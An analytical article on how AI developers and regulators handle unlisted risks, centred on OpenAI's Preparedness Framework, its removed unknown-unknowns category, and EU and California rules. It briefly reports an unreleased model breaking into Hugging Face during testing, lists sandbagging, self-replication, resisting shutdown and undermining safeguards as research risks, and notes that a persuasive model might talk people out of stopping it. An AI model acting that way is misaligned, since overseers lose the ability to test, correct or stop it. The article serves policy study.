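# Unknown unknowns in AI preparedness: tracking unnamed risks and forecasting changes in capabilities and jobs

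## What is an unknown unknown, and how does it differ from other risks?

An unknown unknown is a risk that is missing from a list because nobody responsible for the list has thought of it. Two related terms describe risks that people have named. A known known is one whose frequency they can estimate, such as house fires, and a known unknown is one whose likelihood or size they cannot estimate with confidence. Engineers and military planners have used these terms since the 1960s. The terms matter in AI because companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time) also work from lists. Each company decides in advance which severe harms to test its models for, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and does not test for harms missing from its list. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, included a separate line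 on "unknown unknowns" in its safety policy.

### Where the phrase comes from

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. Rumsfeld answered that there are things people know they know, things they know they do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last group tends to cause the difficulty. He declined to say whether the Iraq matter was an unknown unknown when someone asked. Near the end, another reporter objected that the question had been whether he knew of any evidence, and that nobody had asked about anything unknowable.

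The objection was a good one, because the example that made the phrase "unknown unknown" famous was a known unknown. Everyone in the room could describe the event, Iraq handing weapons to terrorists, but they lacked evidence on whether it had happened or would happen.

In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld gave clearer examples. Gravity is a known known. The extent of Iran's nuclear programme was a known unknown, a gap that the right questions might fill. His example of an unknown unknown was the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers used airliners as missiles. He had heard a version of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they served together on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. Some intelligence briefers worried the commission's members by treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening.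 Some countries' missiles later proved more advanced than the briefers' reasoning had suggested.

People in American defence and aerospace were already using the term "unknown unknowns" often enough in the 1960s to shorten it to "unk-unks". In 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker sorted the technical problems of new weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. An engineer named D'Appolonia distinguished the two more carefully in 1979, in evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining. Past cases lead a builder to expect known unknowns, though not to put numbers on them. Neither experience nor theory gives anyone a reason to expect unknown unknowns.

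### Measurable risk, uncertainty and the missing event

Economists have an older, related distinction. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Knight gives several examples of risk. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss is a running cost like wages. An insurer cannot predict whether a particular building will burn, but can estimate roughly how many will among the thousands it covers. For a perfect die, arithmetic gives the odds without any records. Uncertainty in Knight's sense arises when a situation is so close to unique that no group of similar cases exists. For example, a firm launching a new kind of product has an opinion about whether it will sell, but no record of similar launches from which to calculate the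 chance.

Knight's uncertainty is therefore mostly a matter of known unknowns, because the firm can name the outcomes and lacks only the odds. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) point out that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty know every possible event, although he implied that they do. They treat unknown unknowns as a further case, in which people don't know every possible event and therefore lack the odds as well. Knight did leave room for this case. After listing five ways people differ in dealing with uncertainty, he added a possible sixth factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

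| | Has anyone responsible named the event? | Can they estimate its likelihood and size? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Fire losses across many insured buildings |
| Known unknown | Yes | No, or only roughly | The extent of a rival state's nuclear programme |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | The September 2001 attacks, for most American officials |

Missing odds and a missing event cause different trouble in a calculation. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a simple model that insurers use for catastrophic losses:

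X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the size of the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. If someone has named a type of catastrophe but has no data on it, an analyst can still guess how often it will happen and how large the losses will be, and other people can criticize and improve those guesses. If nobody has named it, no one can make those guesses, and the analyst's total counts its losses as zero even though no one judged them to be zero.

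Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is in this harder position, and they contrast it with medicine. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, how it harms the patient and which laboratory tests reveal it. Medicine and pharmacology needed more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable. The contrast is fair for some AI harms, but less so for the ones that developers discuss most, which have had names and descriptions for years.

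### What developers test for

Developers set out those named harms in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks that companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

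The central part of such a policy is the developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a level of ability set in advance, called a capability threshold. The threshold might be that a model gives a person with ordinary training in biology enough help to produce a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards might be filters on the model's answers and tighter security around the files that contain the model. Stelling and colleagues think a good framework commits the developer to pause development or deployment until any missing safeguards are ready.

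The developer runs evaluations, which are sets of tasks scored by a set rule, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Evaluations measure what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk, which also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and against what defences.

Every part of this process requires a description of the harm first. Testers who want to measure hacking ability have to choose a target network, set a goal (such as copying a particular file) and decide what score counts as reaching the threshold, and they could do none of this without the idea of hacking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of risk identification from the International Organization for Standardization, "finding, recognising and describing risks". Estimating the risk, judging whether it is acceptable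 and reducing it all come afterwards, so a risk that nobody describes never reaches those steps. Testers sometimes notice strange behaviour while looking for something else, but they can write a scored test for it only after they have described it.

So when a model passes every evaluation, its developer has learned something about the harms on the list, but concluding that the model is safe in general would repeat the missile briefers' mistake. Long lists may make that mistake more tempting. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning by Koessler and Schuett that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. Koessler and Schuett still recommend using such catalogues because they reduce blind spots. In *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, Browning (2019) describes a question he asks his project management students. Two projects are very similar,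 but one has a list of 100 identified risks and the other has no list. Which is riskier? He complains that many executives get the answer backwards.

### Three different things the phrase describes

In discussions of AI, "unknown unknown" can mean a category of harm that nobody has listed, a new route to a listed harm, or a listed harm whose probability nobody knows.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, finds nothing alarming and releases it. Long conversations with the chatbot then deepen some users' delusions. The test results were correct, but this harm belongs to an unlisted category, so the tests didn't cover it and a report of it would have no natural heading to go under. It is an unknown unknown in the full sense if nobody responsible for the list had thought of it. If they had thought of it but left it off because they judged it minor,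 they made a different kind of mistake.

Suppose that cyberattacks are on the list and the developer has measured how well the model finds flaws in software. An attacker instead has the model phone a company's help desk, in an employee's voice, to ask for a new password. The list includes the harm, but the people who wrote the test hadn't thought of this way of causing it. Whether this is an unknown unknown depends on how detailed the list is meant to be. It is one if the list should cover every way into a company's network, but not if it only needs to name broad categories such as cyberattacks. There is reason to expect gaps like this, because Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model is able and inclined to do, and pay less systematic attention to how people deploy it, including which tools it has, who gets access, and what other software it works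 with.

A biological attack with help from AI is a known unknown, because people have already named the risk but nobody can give a trustworthy probability for it. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The result applied only to the models of the time, and it left open whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier plan or another harmful use for the model. Analysts may disagree about the odds for years, but further experiments can provide evidence about them. Calling this risk an unknown unknown does some harm, because it implies that people can't investigate it.

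These risks need different responses. Better measurement helps with the biological attack. Guarding against the phone call to the help desk requires testers who think more like attackers, and tests of the model in the settings where people will use it. Neither approach would have helped with the delusions, because somebody first had to notice them.

### Unknown to whom?

Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme events outside everyone's expectations, argued that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. His example was the September 2001 attacks, which did not surprise the men who planned them. Barth and Schreft dislike that conclusion because they want a definition that financial regulators can base policy on. They count an event as an unknown unknown if it overturned the common understanding of what was possible, even if somebody had imagined it beforehand.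 By that test, they class the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, whereas Taleb called it a white swan, meaning something that was bound to come.

For a developer's list of risks, it seems more useful to define an unknown unknown relative to the people responsible for the list. The same risk can then be unknown to the developer but familiar to someone else. A psychiatrist might have predicted the trouble with delusional users, and a bank's fraud department would have thought of the help desk at once.

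Browning believes that this is the usual situation. He writes that investigators of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks commonly find that someone working on the project knew the key fact, but it never reached the people in charge. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* says that many so-called unk-unks "are things no one has bothered to find out". Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because an investigator who knows what failed searches the files for warnings about that failure and has no reason to count warnings about things that never happened. Browning gives no figures for how many surprises were knowable, and he accepts that some arise when parts that people understand separately interact in a way nobody foresaw. In those cases there may be no one to ask. But asking people on the project what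 they know takes little effort, so it is a reasonable place for a developer to start even if only a small share of surprises is knowable.

### Why jobs belong in the same inquiry

People who forecast AI's effect on employment also start from a list. They usually take existing occupations, such as bookkeeping and radiography, break each one into tasks and ask which tasks AI could do or speed up. The share of such tasks is the occupation's exposure, which is not the same as the number of jobs lost. This method cannot cover an occupation that does not exist yet, because nobody can list its tasks, just as nobody can write an evaluation for a harm that no one has described.

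Knight gives one reason why the gap is hard to fill. He wrote that businesses make goods before anyone has ordered them mainly because the consumer "does not know what he will want". Producers of familiar goods such as bread can cope because the wants of a large crowd are steadier than those of any one person. This helps much less with a product that no one has seen, and new occupations come partly from such products.

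The two kinds of omission cause opposite errors. A developer who leaves a harm off the list will think a model is safer than it is, while a forecaster who leaves out future occupations will, other things being equal, overestimate how much work will disappear. But a forecaster can also overlook ways for jobs to vanish. A travel agent's job disappears if customers start booking for themselves, even if no machine can do all of the agent's tasks.

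## What did OpenAI's unknown-unknowns category require, and what became of it?

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Mądry, to study catastrophic risks from its models. That December, Mądry told a US Senate forum that the team would start with four areas of risk and would also have a "dedicated workstream" for unknown unknowns, which he described as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking" (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). Twelve days later the company published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

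The four areas became the framework's tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without direction. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category. It could release a model only if the ratings after safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

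OpenAI chose these four as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. They also give some protection against surprises. If a model escaped its developer's control in a way nobody had foreseen, it would probably still need the abilities that the autonomy tests measure. But they protect only against catastrophes that resemble the ones OpenAI had envisioned, and the company acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

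### How a new risk could join the list

OpenAI promised to run a continual process for identifying, analysing and tracking unknown categories of catastrophic risk. It would follow new research and watch for misuse of its products. The procedure for adding a category had four steps:

1. The Preparedness team monitors for unknown unknowns and makes the case for adding any new category it finds. Other teams can propose changes too.
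2. The case goes into a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. It consists of draft wording for the framework and a summary of the evidence for and against the change.
3. The advisory group assesses the case, and its chair forwards it to the leadership with suggested next steps.
4. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board can reverse the decision.

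A fast track allowed for urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly.

If the team had come to believe that a model could help someone cause a financial crisis, it would have had to define the risk and describe four levels of it. These might have ranged from "no more useful than a finance textbook" to "able to set off a crisis alone". The team would also have had to find evidence, which is scarce for something that has never happened. The framework contains no guidance on how much evidence is enough.

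OpenAI wrote even less about how the team should search. It described in some detail how to handle a discovery, but gave no method for making one and set no staffing level or minimum effort. The leadership could also act without the advisory group, whose members it appointed. A team that found a new risk and failed to persuade the chief executive could therefore only hope that the board would step in.

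### What could a "Low" rating mean?

The framework included a sample scorecard, with one row for each risk and ratings for the model before and after safeguards. The fifth row, "Unknown Unknowns", is rated Low in both cases. OpenAI labelled the contents purely illustrative, so they are not findings about any real model.

For the other four categories, OpenAI wrote sample tests that could justify the rating. In one of the cybersecurity tests, professionals look for bugs in badly configured web servers, and the testers count how many more bugs the professionals find with a model's help. OpenAI wrote no sample test for unknown unknowns and did not define the four levels for them, though it had defined them for every other category.

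Low could mean that the team searched for new kinds of risk and found none worth adding. That would be worth knowing only if the team had searched hard, because a team that hadn't searched at all would also have found nothing.

A rating of low could also be an estimate of how much danger lies outside the list, without naming any of it. The estimate might reasonably be higher for a model with a new ability, such as speech, than for a small update to a familiar one. Zvi Mowshowitz read the row this way in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the framework's later revision. On a scale where 1 is low and 4 is critical, he had given GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, about 2.2 for unknown unknowns, slightly more than for any named category. No test could confirm that number, but people make similar judgements when they decide how much to save for emergencies they can't predict.

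The rating after safeguards is harder to interpret, because training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does little to reduce a danger nobody has described. Only general precautions could lower this rating, such as releasing the model to a few users first and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

It is also unclear what a High rating would have led to. The scorecard lists unknown unknowns among its tracked categories, but the framework's text counts only four such categories. If the release rule did apply to unknown unknowns, the team could have blocked a model without naming a problem, and the engineers would have had nothing specific to fix. A company might want to be able to block a model it does not understand, but it would need to decide in advance what would justify lifting the block. OpenAI did not set such criteria.

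### The Preparedness Challenge

The workstream's most visible product was a public competition, the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI announced it together with the new team, before publishing the framework, and later described it as part of the unknown-unknowns work. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries and hoped to recruit staff from among the strongest entrants. Graders judged entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage.

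Hundreds of entries arrived in half a dozen languages. Winners described how people might use AI to cause a financial crisis in a strategically important country, stop people from getting medical care, interfere with a patient's dose of medicine, or crash planes by disrupting their flight paths with radio frequencies. Another winning entry was about ransomware, which already belonged under cybersecurity.

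Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, including online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. Persuasion was already on OpenAI's list of known risks. The entrants' agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI had chosen its categories well, because the announcement inviting people to enter also listed those categories, with "individualized persuasion" at the top.

The competition's subject also limited what it could find. OpenAI asked about catastrophic misuse, which gave entrants little reason to write about harm to ordinary users from ordinary conversations, or about slow changes in the economy. OpenAI wrote that the exercise had helped it identify new types of risk and would improve its testing. None of the winning topics it published became a category of its own.

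### Did OpenAI ever score the category?

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, with each major release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, lists six releases for which OpenAI had published Preparedness findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 has a score for unknown unknowns. In the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI referred to "the four Preparedness Framework categories" and rated three low and persuasion borderline medium. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

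Despite the missing score, OpenAI did ask more than 100 outside testers to look for novel risks, among other things, before it released GPT-4o. During testing, the model occasionally began to imitate the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI added a program that detects unapproved voices and stops the conversation. The imitation was far from catastrophic, but it shows that people can find unexpected behaviour by exploring a model without a fixed script.

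OpenAI did less of this for GPT-4.5. Because models still scored poorly on test sets built from red teaming of other recent models, it relied on those sets instead of asking people to attack the new model directly. These tests can show whether a new model resists old attacks, but they are a poor way to discover kinds of failure that earlier testers didn't find.

### The 2025 version

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, drawn partly from a framework by Meta.

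| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a chain of causes from frontier AI to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model (an account of who or what could cause harm, and how) ends in severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021 |
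| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

Three Tracked Categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of the model autonomy category. In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new version, OpenAI reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three.

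OpenAI also introduced Research Categories, for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. There are five of these:

- Long-range Autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- Sandbagging, or performing differently on tests than in real use, for instance by doing badly on purpose
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
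- Undermining Safeguards
- Nuclear and Radiological

OpenAI promised to study these risks, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It defined High and Critical thresholds for the Tracked Categories but not for these risks.

OpenAI removed persuasion, the danger that most Challenge entrants had written about, from the framework. It argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society, and said it would handle its own part through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. It wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which one it failed. Mowshowitz thought only the last criterion could explain the decision, and he considered it a bad reason. A sufficiently persuasive model might talk people out of stopping it, and harm that had looked reversible would then be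 permanent.

Version 2 also dropped the unknown-unknowns section. In 2023 OpenAI had listed the search for unknown unknowns second among the framework's five key elements. None of the twelve items in the change log appended to version 2 mentions the removal. The log covers the five criteria, the Research Categories, the moves of persuasion and nuclear risks, and new kinds of internal report. OpenAI even noted there that it was dropping the labels "low" and "medium" and giving less priority to safety drills. Neither its separate explanation of changes to the categories nor its public announcement mentions unknown unknowns. OpenAI called the log a list of "key changes", so it did not promise to include everything, but the removal of a key element surely belonged there. Mowshowitz warned his readers that the log was incomplete.

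OpenAI can still add a category under version 2. It decides what to track through a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. It reviews the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. Version 2 keeps the fast track, but it does not explicitly assign a team to look for risks outside the list, and it has no monthly report on such risks.

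### Why an unnamed risk cannot qualify

The five criteria help OpenAI choose among risks that somebody has already proposed. Someone has to describe how the harm would happen to show that a risk is plausible, and know which ability to test to show that it is measurable. Nobody could have done either for the risk of chatbots deepening people's delusions until someone had thought of it.

Read literally, the first criterion is a little looser than this, because it must be "possible to identify" a path to severe harm, and someone may later notice a path that nobody has noticed today. In practice, OpenAI's staff can apply the criterion only to a risk they already know about. The Research Categories relax the requirement for a good test, but each also starts with a description of an ability.

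Known risks can also be missing from the list. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an academic analysis, found that OpenAI's policy requests evaluations for only a small minority of AI risks. The abilities it leaves out include developing lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, two dangers people have discussed for years.

### Would gradual job loss qualify?

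OpenAI does not discuss job loss in the framework, so readers have to infer from the wording of the criteria whether it qualifies. Suppose that over ten years AI takes over much of today's office work.

This is plausible in OpenAI's sense because the chain of causes is easy to describe. Models learn to do more office tasks, and employers hire fewer people to do them.

It could also be severe. If five million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, their losses would total $250 billion a year, which is in the range that OpenAI set. But employers would save much of that money, and some of it would reach customers as lower prices. OpenAI does not specify whether "economic damage" means the losses of the people harmed or a loss to the economy as a whole. If it means the latter, there might be no damage.

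Measurement is a bigger problem, because a test of a model's ability does not closely track everything that determines job losses. Testers can find out whether a model keeps accounts correctly, but how many bookkeepers lose their jobs also depends on the software's price, the law, whether clients trust the software, and how much more bookkeeping they buy once it is cheap.

It is debatable whether job loss is a net new harm. Machines displaced workers long before 2021, but the criterion also depends on scale and cost. Job loss could meet it if AI replaced work that the software of 2021 could not do, or replaced work far more cheaply than that software could.

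The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Gradual job loss is not instantaneous, and governments can try remedies such as unemployment benefits and retraining. Someone could argue that the harm is irremediable if such remedies usually fail, but that argument would need evidence about workers whom earlier machines displaced.

Gradual job loss would therefore probably fail the last criterion and perhaps the one on measurement. A fair reason to leave it out is that OpenAI's main tool under the framework is to hold back a model until safeguards are ready, and no single model would be responsible for ten years of lost jobs. But the rule also means that a slow harm that could be remedied can grow very large without qualifying, even if nobody remedies it. OpenAI could study job loss as a Research Category, where the criteria do not apply, but it has not made job loss one.

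### Was the removal a mistake?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the removal in one line of a footnote, which calls the change good because the category "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post gives no further argument, but OpenAI never defined the category's levels in the scorecard or proposed a test, which supports the claim that it made no sense. The two system cards without a score are consistent with the claim that OpenAI ignored it. According to the same post, OpenAI also ignored its promises to have independent auditors check its scorecard results and to test versions of its models that it had trained further for particular kinds of misuse.

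Mowshowitz thought the removal was a serious error. He called it "doomed" to defend only against moves that one can lay out in detail. Under version 2, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a severe harm could happen and match safeguards to each, so they add none for ways they haven't thought of. Mowshowitz accepted that this can work while models do only what people can anticipate, but he expected it to fail once a model is more capable than the people who write the list. Similarly, a weak chess player can rightly expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will lose the game.

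He also said that OpenAI used to treat unknown unknowns as a threat without having to identify them first, but will now revise the framework once they become known. This gives the 2023 framework too much credit because, apart from the scorecard row, its procedure was also to find a risk, name it and add it to the list. The practical difference was that the 2023 framework gave a team the job of looking for such risks and a regular occasion to report.

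The LessWrong post is persuasive about the rating, which nobody could have defended with evidence. It is less persuasive about the search, because OpenAI could have deleted the rating and still required it. Acting on Mowshowitz's argument would take precautions that grow with a model's general ability, whether or not anyone can describe the harm they are meant to prevent. Neither version of the framework had these in any developed form.

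### Who looks now?

The Preparedness Framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach while publishing a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new laws. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson named nobody responsible for risks outside them, although that may be part of Jain's job.

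On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) gives two reasons in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also believed that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* in September. The break-in was a cyberattack, a category the framework already listed. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

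OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models above a set level of capability, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. This is a step towards what Mowshowitz wanted, since the rule applies to every model above that level, whether or not anyone predicts that a particular model will misbehave. But the monitoring programs still have to detect "concerning activity", and somebody has to decide what counts as concerning.

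## What do other frameworks and the law require for risks not on the list?

OpenAI has no written plan for finding risks outside its list, which is common among AI companies. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and none got more than 10% for its commitments to look for unknown risks. Nine got zero, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The European Union now asks companies to do more than this, while California mostly asks them to keep the promises they have published.

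### What twelve companies promise in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

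In the criterion on unknown risks, a search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the mark and a search by outsiders for 30%. Both searches must take place before release and have the purpose of finding unknown risks. The researchers had in mind open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms. The searchers can look for new kinds of harm or for new ways a listed harm could happen. For a high mark, the company must also describe the time, resources, expertise and access to the model that the searchers will have, and explain why these are enough.

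Amazon got 10% on both parts. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, and the chipmaker NVIDIA got 10% on the first part only, which works out at 7%. They earned these marks for very little. Amazon and G42 had suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA had written that it may test for "emerging risks". (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which did not do G42 much good here.)

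A company could improve its score on most subjects by copying a competitor. If it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve companies had written down for each criterion, it would score 54% overall but still only 10% on unknown risks, because none of the twelve has promised more.

Meta did much better on a separate criterion, scoring 63% for noticing new risks after release. G42 and Cohere scored 25%, and everyone else scored 10% or less. Monitoring after release is a sensible way to catch harms that build up slowly, but a poor way to find out that a model can help with a new kind of weapon, especially if anyone can download the model and the company cannot take it back.

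All these scores are for written commitments, and the researchers warn that practice may be better or worse. For example, Anthropic published an account of open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because the practice does not appear in its framework and might have been a discontinued experiment. OpenAI got no credit for the outside testers who explored GPT-4o either. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether companies look for unknown risks, but better evidence that a company could stop looking without breaking a promise in its framework.

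### Have newer frameworks changed this?

The researchers scored frameworks from 2025, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to explain in each report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. Each report must cover at least four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Outsiders can criticise a list more easily when they know the rule behind it. But Anthropic does not commit to a dedicated search for risks that the rule would miss, so it would probably still score zero, or 10% from a generous marker.

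Google DeepMind's update is smaller. The company introduced "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to a note added in April 2026 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These levels give earlier warning of harms in domains DeepMind already watches, but they don't identify new domains. DeepMind also added detail on how it manages risks, starting with how it identifies them. This would raise its score only if the detail included a dedicated search before release. The previous version scored zero, although DeepMind described it as including "systematic risk identification".

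### The European Union's duty to look further

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have to meet these duties.

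Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list resembles the companies' own because it draws on their work. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

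Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in these steps:

1. The company lists risks that could come from its model, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It must take into account general research and forecasts, what it knows about its own and similar models (including accidents and near misses), and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
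2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on this list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks of this model.
4. It writes scenarios of how each systemic risk could come about, and then goes on to estimate probability and severity.

For the second step, a risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six other characteristics strengthen the case, including speed, difficulty of reversal and the power of a few people to cause great damage. The company also considers possible sources of risk, which include 14 abilities of models, 10 tendencies (such as colluding with other AI systems) and 13 features of the setting (such as the number of users). The drafters called these lists of sources non-exhaustive.

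The Code can therefore cover risks that OpenAI's five criteria exclude, including slow, reversible harms and harms that are hard to measure. Signatories must normally set measurable levels of risk, but for a risk other than the four specified risks, they may use other criteria if such levels do not suit it.

In the first step, companies must draw on examples that include public mental health and economic security. A company that went through the list conscientiously would have had a category for chatbots that deepen users' delusions. It would also have had to consider gradual job loss, but it might have decided that this risk was not specific to the most advanced models because cheaper, older ones could do much of the same office work.

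However, the procedure does not require anyone to explore a model for the purpose of finding new categories of risk. Signatories must include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but they do this while analysing a risk they have already identified. If testers exploring a model's hacking ability find something unrelated, the company should take it into account when it next draws up its list.

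The regulator, the AI Office, may not fill this gap. The drafters complained that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", because the Office's small staff was always working to urgent deadlines. They asked for a foresight unit of people who have done technical work on advanced AI. Without one, the Office will have less to tell companies about risks they have missed.

### What California requires

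California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. As Stelling and colleagues report, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company whose framework doesn't promise to search for unknown risks can't violate it by failing to search. If anything, the fine gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep such a promise vague or leave it out.

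The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only "foreseeable and material" risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

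This leaves out harm that builds up through many small incidents, however large the total. A chatbot that damaged the mental health of 100,000 people, one conversation at a time, would not qualify, and neither would ten years of job losses. A new kind of disaster would qualify only if it involved one of the listed kinds of conduct. Loss of control is broad enough to cover some unforeseen harms, but probably not a financial crash caused by thousands of models following similar instructions.

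### How OpenAI answers both sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it must have under the EU Code. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", with California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework.

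OpenAI lists the same four categories of risk that the EU specifies. They include manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes three tiers of risk for each of the other categories, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It describes no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

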